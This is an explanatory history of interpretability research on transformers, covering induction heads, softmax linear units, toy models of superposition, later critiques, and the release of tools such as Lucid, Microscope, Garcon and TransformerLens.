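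Induction heads also show how simpler explanations can mislead. A picture of the second head's attention shows that it attends to "Gigamuru", but not that it depends on a head in the layer below. Gradient-based attribution can also fail, because when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to the scores barely alters the result. The method may then assign almost no credit to the first "Doctor", the word that made the match possible.

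### Missing layers and later corrections

The largest gap in Elhage and colleagues' account is that it omits MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer. Because many attention heads interact with those layers, the method could explain less than the remaining third of a normal model. The team had tried to interpret MLP neurons but had little success, except with some early neurons that respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In a note added in February 2023, Olah still called the limited understanding of MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness. Olah was relieved that other researchers had also found typical neurons in language models to be polysemantic.

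The equations also leave out biases and layer normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads it. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" treats these omissions as minor, since most of both can be absorbed into the neighbouring weights. The small size of the models is a more serious limit. The paper says that induction heads also form in large models but leaves the evidence to a second paper.

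Olah later posted a correction to the diagram that showed which heads in the two-layer model were connected. For K-composition, the diagram was supposed to show

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

with W_QK from the second-layer head and W_OV from the first-layer head. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. To save time, the team's software rearranged the multiplication, as it did for eigenvalues. That shortcut does not work for norms. If A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and B has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), then AB has a norm of 1 but BA has a norm of 0.

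The faulty calculation happened to respond very strongly to induction heads and filter out most other connections. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic explanation still holds, but the model was more complicated than the paper had suggested. The intended measure may not be ideal either. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) found that a different measure showed known connections between heads more clearly than earlier ones such as the Composition Score.

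Another of the framework's predictions failed in practice. The individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) reported in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates are special. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each coordinate. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, because the special coordinates did not appear in a small language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam. The framework's equations therefore describe a trained network correctly but do not predict every effect of training.

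### A website in place of a journal

The paper appeared on a new website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, named after the Distill series. The team explains on the home page that they would previously have submitted such work to Distill. With the journal on hiatus, they followed David Ha's example and made their own site.

When the site launched, the team released its first paper along with two descriptions of its software tools, a set of exercises and a series of videos that it called "very rough informal talks". One of the researchers said that the paper covered roughly the first half of the videos, so viewers could learn about results that Anthropic had not yet written up. Evan Hubinger watched the whole series and, in a forum post called *Transformer Circuits*, described the work as the most exciting progress in interpretability since the original Circuits thread.

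In the exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, readers write the weights of attention heads by hand. In the first, they combine two heads that each attend to the previous token to fetch information from two tokens back. In the others, they build an induction head, once with position numbers and once with K-composition. The team had found that writing out individual weights exposed gaps in its own understanding. Handmade curve detectors had served as a similar test of the earlier work on InceptionV1.

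Nanda, one of the paper's main authors, called it long, dense and at times confusing in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda recorded a three-hour commentary on the paper, which also covers the parts Nanda thought were a waste of time and those that might not replicate.

The new site had no equivalent of Distill's public peer review. The researchers decided when a paper was ready and whom to ask for comments. In this paper's acknowledgements, they thanked Hubinger and Martin Wattenberg, among others, for detailed feedback. They also thanked a longer list of people for support, comments or conversations, including Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and Chelsea Voss, who had worked on the Circuits thread at OpenAI. Readers cannot see what any of them objected to, or whether the paper changed in response. Some of the early praise came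 from people who had helped with the draft. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, who is not named in the acknowledgements, told Quanta Magazine that the paper gave "a very nice characterization" of the very simple case.

Journal review probably would not have caught the error in the diagram, because the fault was in the software and the printed formula was right. The site does have a section under each paper for comments, replications and corrections, an idea that came from Distill. Olah wrote both entries under this paper.

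The site has its own web address, and its home page left open the possibility of collaborations with other institutions. It is still less neutral than Distill was, since one company's researchers run it and wrote nearly everything on it. Running it themselves lets them publish work that no journal would accept. Since 2023 they have regularly posted collections of small results, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June asks readers to treat these like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper.

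## Induction heads and superposition: Anthropic's papers of 2022

In their work on small transformers, Elhage and colleagues had not shown that induction heads matter in models of a useful size, and they could not interpret the neurons in MLP layers. Anthropic published three papers on these problems in 2022. The March paper was about induction heads. The June and September papers were about polysemantic neurons and their likely cause, superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

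### Measuring in-context learning

Language models usually predict the later parts of a document better than the beginning, because they have more text to go on. Olsson and colleagues called this improvement, which happens without any change to the model's weights, in-context learning. Other researchers often use the term more narrowly for few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several worked examples of a task and the model has to complete a new one. Olsson and colleagues preferred the broad meaning because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, but they admitted that it does not isolate any particular behaviour.

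Their measure uses the model's loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The measure is then

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many passages. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 20% at position 50 and 30% at position 500. The losses are 1.61 and 1.20, and the score is −0.41. A more negative score means more in-context learning, although Olsson and colleagues usually quote the size of the gap without the minus sign. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and found that other choices led to the same conclusions.

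### A sudden change early in training

The team studied 34 transformers. Some were small models of one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion weights. The rest included small models with a modified design. The team saved copies of each model during training to see when its abilities appeared.

In every model with more than one layer, most of the in-context learning appeared in a short period early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The gap between the two losses was below 0.15 before this period, then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. For the large models, the change came perhaps 1% or 2% of the way through training. It was big enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

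Induction heads formed in the same period of training in which in-context learning improved sharply. Olsson and colleagues could not read the weights of large models well enough to identify these heads by their mechanism, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, a test from an earlier paper. When a token appeared again, the head had to attend to the token that had followed it the first time and raise that following token's logit. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never went through the sharp improvement.

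The team also compared predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after the change. The models became much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which had already appeared in the text. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. An induction head would cause both effects.

### Six arguments of unequal strength

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They offered six arguments and graded each one. The table gives their grades for this claim, which is harder to support than the claim that induction heads account for at least some in-context learning.

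| Argument | Kind of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| A change of design shifts both together | Interventional | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| The same heads do more abstract tasks | Selected examples | – | – | Plausibility only |
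| The known mechanism should help with later tokens | Mechanistic | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | Analogy | – | – | Analogy only |

The researchers pointed out an obvious weakness in the first argument. Models may first learn to combine heads from different layers at this point, which would make several useful mechanisms possible at once, including induction heads. The researchers also had only about 15 saved copies of each large model, so two changes could look simultaneous when they weren't.

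For the second argument, they altered the design so that an induction head no longer needed help from an earlier layer. Each head could mix the key at position j with the key at the previous position:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

The model learned the value of s, between 0 and 1, during training. In the earlier example, the key at "Gigamuru" could now carry information about "Doctor", so a first-layer head could find it. One-layer models with this design did go through the sudden change, and two-layer models went through it sooner than usual. This is good evidence that induction heads are enough to produce the improvement, though larger models could also have other mechanisms.

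The third and strongest argument comes from removing one attention head at a time from the small models and measuring the score again. The team ran more than 50,000 such tests across the project. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, where removing a head can also disrupt neurons that depend on it. The team did not run these tests on the full-scale models, for which the compute needed rises faster than the size of the model.

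In the same tests, removing most of the other heads from small attention-only models appeared to increase in-context learning. This is probably because damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more errors for it to correct using context, so the in-context learning score can improve even as the model gets worse.

The fourth argument used three heads from the 13-billion-weight model. All three passed the test with random tokens, and one also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the correct type. So a head that copies exact sequences can also match by meaning, but three chosen heads cannot show how much of a large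 model's in-context learning works this way.

The last two arguments depend heavily on small models. Olsson and colleagues reasoned that a head that looks up earlier examples should be more useful when there are more examples to find, and they saw no sign in their measurements of a different mechanism in large models. But one of those measurements, the score, was puzzlingly similar for a two-layer model and the 13-billion-weight model. Large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, long before position 50, so the score probably misses much of what makes them better at using context.

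Two outside researchers described their own results in comments under the paper. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, found heads that met the definition of an induction head in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two publicly available families of models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well the simple description of induction heads fits Redwood's two-layer models. He replaced an induction head's attention with a rule that looked for exact matches to the current token. This recovered about 65% of the performance lost by removing the head, and a rule that also matched the last two tokens recovered another 10%. The simple description was therefore mostly right for these models, but incomplete.

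### Later tests on larger models

The most serious challenge came from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compared induction heads with function vector heads. Function vector heads carry a compact representation of a task. If a prompt pairs several countries with their capitals, for example, these heads pass on something like "give the capital". Researchers can add that representation to a model's calculation to make the model do the task without useful examples.

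*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already hinted at a difference between the two. In the model GPT-J, the heads that mattered most for such tasks attended to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might. But several of them did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. For each of 19 tasks, they gave the models ten examples followed by a new question, and replaced the output of selected heads with its average value. At first, removing induction heads reduced accuracy, as other researchers had found. But heads that score highly as induction heads tend to score fairly highly as function vector heads too, so the experiment could have been removing some function vector heads by accident.

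They therefore removed the induction heads again, this time sparing the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this did about as little harm as removing heads at random. Accuracy still fell substantially when they removed function vector heads and spared the induction heads. The difference between the two effects was larger in larger models.

This is strong evidence against the idea that induction heads drive few-shot learning in large models. It is weaker evidence against what Olsson and colleagues proposed, because they defined in-context learning by the loss at different positions. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. In their smallest models, neither kind of head mattered much more than random ones,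 which fits poorly with the 2022 results. The two experiments removed heads in different ways, so they do not directly contradict each other.

Induction heads may still help few-shot learning develop. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had begun as induction heads, but no function vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Testing this would require blocking induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still form.

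On tasks closer to copying, the original claim has held up better. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose patterns they had to pick up from the context. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect, but Yin and Steinhardt found that this kind of comparison could mislead.

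The timing of the sudden change also seems to depend partly on the training data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads emerge more slowly when the context is longer. In 2022, Lieberum found that a small model could learn them from artificial sequences only four tokens long.

### Softmax linear units: making neurons easier to name

Researchers could find induction heads without understanding any neurons, but most of a transformer's weights are in its MLP layers. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to make those layers easier to interpret by changing the model. They suspected that superposition made neurons polysemantic, so they looked for a design that would make the model more likely to represent each feature with its own neuron.

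They changed the activation function, the step that turns a neuron's total into its activation. In the standard version for language models, each neuron's activation depends only on its own total. In a softmax linear unit, or SoLU, the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of totals for a layer, and softmax turns them into shares, as it does with attention scores. If four neurons have totals of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a share of 95% and has an activation of about 3.8. If the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 1, each neuron gets a share of 25% and has an activation of 0.25. The totals add up to 4 in both cases, but a feature that has one neuron to itself keeps about 95% of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons keeps only 25%.

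SoLU alone made neurons look much clearer, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. With an extra layer normalization after SoLU, they performed almost exactly as well as ordinary models of the same size, up to about 50 billion weights.

To test whether the neurons were easier to interpret, some of the researchers looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which design the model used. For each neuron, they read about 20 passages that strongly activated it and had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

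In models of one to 40 layers, the team found such a rule for about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons in each group, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. The team also tested a 16-layer model that had the extra normalization without SoLU. Its share was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models, so the new activation function may account for only part of the improvement.

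The new models were still useful for exploring. The team had made almost no progress with the first MLP layers of ordinary language models, but in SoLU models it quickly found neurons that joined tokens into words or distinguished the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Neurons in the middle layers were more abstract. One responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. Some neurons in the last layers split words back into tokens, the reverse of the early ones. For example, one raised the probability of "rag" after "st" when the model was writing "stragglers".

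### Features that were only hidden

The extra normalization that restored performance may also have undone some of SoLU's benefit. It divides a layer's activations by their overall spread, so scaling them all by the same factor does not change the output. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread across many neurons, but the normalization can enlarge it again. Someone looking at the activations between the two steps sees only small numbers and may ignore them.

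Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that pattern. Many more of the weaker activations came from unrelated text after the normalization than before it. The test was informal, covered one neuron, and was not blind. But the result matched the team's impression of other neurons, and it explains why performance recovered.

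The model's performance fell when the researchers made superposition difficult and recovered when they gave the model a way around the obstacle. They considered this the first real evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons, although they called it circumstantial. The result also meant that SoLU could give a false sense of understanding, because some features had become easier to read and others harder to notice.

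Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. The evaluators saw only passages that strongly activated a neuron, but a neuron with one meaning when it is very active can have several when it is less active. The problem is worse if researchers design a model to do well on this measure. The figures of 35% and 60% are therefore best read as the share of neurons whose strongest activations made sense.

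### Five features in two dimensions

Nobody had a list of the true features of a real language model, so nobody could check directly whether it stored more features than it had neurons. For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues built networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. The network receives a list of feature values, x, compresses it into a shorter list, h, and tries to reconstruct the original:

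h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With five features and two hidden dimensions, W is a table of weights with two rows and five columns. Each column is an arrow on a plane, showing how the network represents one feature. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b contains a bias for each feature. Training reduces the squared errors, weighted by the importance that the researchers assigned to each feature.

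WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of arrows. If every arrow has length 1, the dot product of an arrow with itself is 1. For two arrows at right angles it is 0, so neither feature interferes with the other, and for opposite arrows it is −1. A plane has room for only two arrows at right angles, so any further arrow interferes with at least one of them.

The researchers then varied the probability that a feature was absent from an example, which they called sparsity. An absent feature had a value of 0, and the others had random values between 0 and 1. The number of features the network stored depended on sparsity.

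| How often each feature is absent | Examples with two or more features present | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% of the time | 26% | Four features, in two opposite pairs |
| 90% of the time | 8% | All five features, as a pentagon |

When all features are always present, any overlap causes constant errors. The network gives the two most important features a dimension each and does not represent the other three, for which its best output is their average value, 0.5.

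At 80% sparsity, putting two features in opposite directions is worthwhile. Say the first feature points right and the third points left. If only the first is present, with a value of 0.8, then h is 0.8 to the right. The network calculates 0.8 for the first feature and −0.8 for the third, and the ReLU changes −0.8 to 0, so both outputs are correct. If the third is also present with a value of 0.5, the two partly cancel, and the network outputs 0.3 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.5. But any given pair is present together in only 4% of examples, so the gain from storing an extra feature outweighs these errors.

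Without the ReLU, the network would be linear and would output −0.8 for the absent feature, so the overlap would cause an error every time. This is why the linear models in the paper never stored more features than they had dimensions.

At 90% sparsity the five arrows form a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Neighbouring features now have a positive product, which the ReLU alone cannot remove, so the network also needs a negative bias. Suppose each arrow has a length of 1.2 and each bias is −0.45. (These numbers are chosen to make the example simple, and a trained network would settle on slightly different ones.) If only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the calculation for each feature is

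- first feature: 1.44 − 0.45 = 0.99
- its two neighbours: 0.445 − 0.45 = −0.005, which becomes 0
- the two features farther away: −1.165 − 0.45 = −1.615, which becomes 0

The network has recovered all five values almost perfectly from two numbers. This recovery fails when features appear together. If the first and third features are both 1, they cancel each other and the network outputs 0 for both. For the second feature, which lies between them, it outputs 0.445 + 0.445 − 0.45 = 0.44, although that feature is absent. Training still produces this arrangement because two or more features appear together in only 8% of examples.

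The changes between arrangements were abrupt. In larger versions, features settled into triangles, pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model, but they were more confident that superposition itself, and its dependence on sparsity, would carry over to real networks.

### Why shared neurons follow from this

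At most one arrow in the pentagon can point straight up or down. The others all have a sideways component, so the first hidden number responds to at least four unrelated features. That resembles a polysemantic neuron, but the hidden numbers are not quite neurons. The whole pentagon could be rotated without changing the output, so neither axis has a special meaning.

The team therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes each hidden number behave like an ordinary neuron. When features were common, a network with ten features and five neurons gave each neuron one feature and left out the other five. As features became rarer, more neurons took on several. At the highest sparsity, the network represented each feature with a different pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs.

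A third version had to calculate the absolute value of each input, so it used features in superposition as well as storing them. Some of its neurons had one meaning and others had several, as in real networks. Many responded most strongly to one feature and more weakly to others, so they would have passed the SoLU test despite being polysemantic.

The theory also fits the observation that polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers of InceptionV1. Those layers detect more specific features, such as floppy ears, which appear far less often than edges. Rarer features interfere with each other less often when they share neurons, so the toy model predicts more sharing in later layers. Elhage and colleagues regarded such matches as their best evidence that the model was relevant to real networks. The matches are encouraging, but the researchers knew about most of these patterns before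 they built the model.

Superposition might also help explain why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. Overlapping features give an attacker extra ways to disturb an important one. The toy models became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition increased. The researchers hesitated to apply this explanation to real systems, since other theories explain such attacks without superposition.

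### Ways to remove or undo superposition

If superposition is the cause, researchers can try to train models without it. This was easy in the toy models, where a penalty on the total size of the activations removed superposition but increased the errors. A language model's performance could suffer greatly, because it stores information about so many rare things. Elhage and colleagues gave themselves as an example, since they have modest public profiles and their names probably make up less than one in a million tokens. They thought that designs in which only some neurons run for each token might lose less performance.

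The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and look for its feature directions after training. If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long list, a program can try to work out the list from many examples. Mathematicians had studied this problem, called sparse coding, for decades. Applying it to a large language model would mean analysing millions of neurons over billions of tokens, without knowing how many features to look for. A researcher could also combine the two approaches by training a model with less superposition and then looking for the features that are still in superposition.

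The second approach became more popular. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), an Anthropic paper on a full-size language model, credits the toy models with prompting attempts to decode superposition by dictionary learning, a form of sparse coding. The best-known example is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers later used to find extra curve detectors in InceptionV1.

### What later work confirmed and disputed

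The toy results are secure. Researchers at three other organizations reproduced parts of them before publication and described their work in comments under the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research found that the choice of activation function strongly affected when superposition appeared. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced several of the main results "with very little fuss". Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly and found an arrangement that the original team had missed, in which the network gives both features nearly the same direction and confuses them.

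Later theory has extended the model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that weight decay, a common training rule that keeps weights small, can control how much superposition a toy model develops. It also linked superposition to scaling laws, the regular fall in a model's loss as the model grows. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) generalised that theory and reported that the toy model's loss is lower when some features are much more common than others, because the network adapts its representation to the imbalance.

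*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", though it also reports that researchers have extracted many features that are clearer than individual neurons, and that changing some of these affects a model's behaviour. The review attributes superposition to designs that permit it and does not treat it as inevitable in every network, so the approach behind SoLU may still be viable.

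Polysemantic neurons are not enough to prove superposition, because they can also arise when features do not overlap, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. In two dimensions, for example, two features can be at right angles to each other and both tilted 45 degrees from the axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features never interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore call a representation superposed only if its feature directions overlap and some method can recover each feature from it.

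The second condition depends on the method used to read the features back. Theorists have shown that a layer can store an enormous number of features if few are present at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the features are read back by a simple linear calculation. But according to results collected by Shi and colleagues, doubling the number of features present at once requires roughly four times as many dimensions for the linear method, and only about twice as many for a slower method that searches for the best combination. A feature could therefore be recoverable in principle but not by the next layer, which can only do a quick calculation.

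Elhage and colleagues had suggested that real networks imitate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. Shi and colleagues describe proofs that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more neurons to compute the answers than to store them. The imitation is therefore more limited than the storage results alone would suggest, although the proofs do not cover language.

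Sparse autoencoders score well on several common tests, but a good score is poor evidence that the features they extract are directions the model really uses. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from random starting points scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on several of those tests. Better evidence comes from changing a feature inside the model and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

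## What was released and what was held back

Anyone could read the group's papers for free, but an outsider who wants to check a result also needs the trained model, the code for the experiment and often the data. If the model is too large for one computer, they also need special software to inspect it. Google and OpenAI released most of this for their work on image networks, while Anthropic released much less for its work on language models.

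| Project | Code | Trained model | Data and ready-made results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* (Google, 2017) | Notebook, added with Lucid in 2018 | InceptionV1, public | ImageNet photographs, public |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Google, 2018) | Lucid and notebooks | InceptionV1, public | ImageNet, public |
| Activation atlases (Google and OpenAI, 2019) | Notebooks | InceptionV1, public | ImageNet, public |
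| Circuits thread (OpenAI, 2020–2021) | Lucid and notebooks | InceptionV1, public | ImageNet, Microscope and web pages of weights |
| *Multimodal Neurons* (OpenAI, 2021) | Code for some diagrams | CLIP, in the size the team studied | Microscope pages, but not CLIP's training data |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Anthropic, 2021) | One display tool, but not the experiments | Not released | Exercises and videos |
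| *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Anthropic, 2022) | Not released | Not released | Measurements for 34 models |
| *Softmax Linear Units* (Anthropic, 2022) | Not released | Not released | Examples in the paper |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) | Notebooks | Small enough for readers to train | Artificial data that the code generates |

InceptionV1 was already public and six years old when the Circuits thread began, so the team could publish its findings without anyone releasing a new model. CLIP was new, and OpenAI had to decide to release it.

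### Lucid

Lucid is a software library for making feature visualizations and related diagrams. Google released it on 6 March 2018 together with *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Its notebooks ran in a web browser on Colab, a free Google service that gave users access to a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that runs neural networks quickly. One notebook reproduced some of the results in *Feature Visualization*, which had appeared four months earlier. The Apache 2.0 licence allowed anyone to change the code and use it in a commercial product.

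After Olah and Schubert moved to OpenAI, the code for *Lucid* stayed in the online account of TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, and OpenAI's researchers helped to maintain it. The library's introduction invited readers to take part, adding "We're trying to research openly!" A later version warned that *Lucid* was research code that was not guaranteed to work, and that its volunteer maintainers could offer little technical support.

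Nobody maintains the original library any more. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it as archived, which means that people can still copy the code but the project accepts no further changes. The last change was on 6 February 2023. By January 2025, users had made 656 copies, known as forks.

Lucid relied on version 1 of TensorFlow. When Colab switched to version 2, users could at first restore the old version by adding a line to a notebook. Colab later removed that option, so the notebooks no longer ran there as published. One developer therefore made a fork of *Lucid* that works with version 2. Another group, which had no connection with the OpenAI team, adapted the library for PyTorch under the name *Lucent*.

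### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020 OpenAI used Lucid to build Microscope, a website of neuron visualizations for several well-known image models. Readers could choose a model, see its layers as a connected diagram, and open a layer to look at its neurons. According to InfoQ, the site offered photographs that strongly activated a neuron, plots of the neuron's responses to families of artificial images, and feature visualizations.

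Skilled readers could have made these visualizations themselves, since the models and Lucid were already public. But OpenAI said the work was tedious and that visualizing whole networks could take hundreds of GPU hours. OpenAI did it once and gave everyone the results. This cut the time to look up a neuron from minutes to seconds, and the researchers said this speed had been essential for discovering unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors.

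Every neuron had its own link so that people could check claims about it. Someone who read about the car detector, for example, could open its page and those of the wheel and window detectors. A link also made clear which network a researcher meant. This helped people at different institutions, who sometimes lost track of which of the five versions of InceptionV1 they were discussing.

OpenAI's announcement of Microscope puts the number of models at launch at eight in its opening sentence and nine further down. InfoQ and The Next Web (2020) reported eight. VentureBeat reported nine in *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models*, and estimated that the collection contained millions of images, which anyone could reuse under a Creative Commons licence. The first models included a version of ResNet and two winners of a well-known image-recognition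 contest, AlexNet (2012) and InceptionV1 (2014). The site eventually covered at least 13 models. One addition was CLIP, which Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov moved to Microscope as part of Goh and colleagues' work on multimodal neurons.

OpenAI wrote on the site that its main value was in "persistent, shared artifacts" for comparing models over many years. Such long-term comparisons require OpenAI to keep the pages online, and it is unclear whether the company still maintains them in 2026.

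Other people have since built similar collections. Akanksha Devkar has put 5,804 neurons from InceptionV1 online, each with an optimised image and the ten photographs that activate it most. The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* contains up to 100 photographs for each of 2,560 neurons in CLIP, and images made with Lucid. The *LENS Project* organises its pages by label instead of by neuron. For "espresso", it lists black coffee, foam, latte art and the handle of the cup, with a score for each one's importance to the model. It marks the handle as a bias, much like the association between noodles and woks that the activation atlas revealed in the network.

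### What Anthropic shared from its language-model work

Anthropic did not release the language models it trained for its 2021 and 2022 papers, including the tiny attention-only models and the one with 13 billion weights. Olsson and colleagues did publish a large table of measurements from their models, including the results of removing individual attention heads. Readers could look for patterns in these measurements, but they could not run new tests on the models.

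Anthropic shared material more freely when it didn't depend on those models. Its interpretability website opened in December 2021 with the exercises and informal videos described earlier. In 2022 the company published notebooks with *Toy Models of Superposition* so readers could train the small networks themselves and vary the number of features or how often they occurred.

Anthropic also released the code for *PySvelte*, a display tool. Researchers usually write experiments in Python, while interactive web diagrams use JavaScript. With PySvelte, someone who knew web design could build a diagram once, and colleagues could then fill it with their own data using a line of Python. The public version contained one finished diagram, a viewer for attention patterns similar to the one in the paper. Anthropic described the library as "totally unsupported" and warned that many features would not work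 until users wrote their own configuration file. It archived the project on 23 December 2021, a day after the paper appeared, so PySvelte served as a published example rather than a maintained tool.

Neel Nanda later copied PySvelte to build on it, but another developer who worked on the copy found the library slow and hard to install. The replacement, *CircuitsVis* (Cooney and Nanda, 2023), does the same job with more common web software.

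### Garcon, a tool that Anthropic described but did not release

Anthropic's researchers did most of their experiments with an internal program called Garcon. A small model fits on one GPU, so a researcher can load it in a notebook and record whatever happens inside it. The usual notebook methods don't work for a large model, because it is spread over many GPUs, often in several computers. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains how the researchers solved this problem.

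The researcher gives Garcon the location of a saved model, and Garcon starts a server that runs the model with one process on each GPU. The model has named "probe points", such as the activations of the neurons in layer 4. The researcher writes a short function, attaches it to one of these points and sends the model some text. When the calculation reaches that point, the function can save the numbers there or replace them. For example, the function can remove a neuron by setting its activation to zero, and the researcher can then compare the model's predictions with and without it. Garcon keeps track of which GPU holds each part of the model, so the researcher doesn't have to.

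The function runs on the server because sending back every activation would take far too long. A model the size of GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, and their activations for a single token would take up more than nine megabytes at two bytes each. To find the ten passages that most activate each neuron, the team might run millions of passages through a model. A function on the server can keep only the top ten found so far for each neuron and discard the rest.

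Elhage and colleagues reported that they used Garcon for essentially all their interpretability work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook. They could leave a server running with a popular model loaded and start a new experiment almost at once. Other teams at Anthropic had also begun to use it.

The program was only about 1,000 lines long, but it relied so heavily on Anthropic's own model code and computing systems that outsiders couldn't have run it by itself. The article prints a few short examples to illustrate the idea, but they aren't working software, and one uses a variable that it never defines. Elhage and colleagues hoped the description would help other labs, and they invited anyone there who wanted to build something similar to "drop us a note". This was an unusual offer to competitors, although it was most useful to organisations that already had large models and engineers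 to spare.

### Public tools and models that filled the gap

After leaving Anthropic and beginning independent research, Nanda became "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He explains in the introduction to *Transformer Lens* that there was plenty of good free software for training and running language models, but very little for examining their insides. He wrote TransformerLens to fix this. It lets a researcher save, change or remove any internal activation while a model runs. It also made public the idea behind Garcon, a private tool Nanda had used at Anthropic. He modelled TransformerLens's main features on Garcon's, crediting Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah.

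TransformerLens could not supply Anthropic's models, so it used others. According to the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, it can load more than 40 public language models in a single consistent format, including GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Nanda also provided 12 small models similar to those in Anthropic's papers. They come in three designs (attention only, ordinary, and with softmax linear units), each in versions with one, two, three and four layers.

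He also built Neuroscope, a website showing the text passages that most activate each neuron in several of these models. It did for language models roughly what Microscope had done for image models. Neuronpedia, a larger public site, started in 2023 and covers many more models. Its developers add features for particular research projects and then make them available to everyone.

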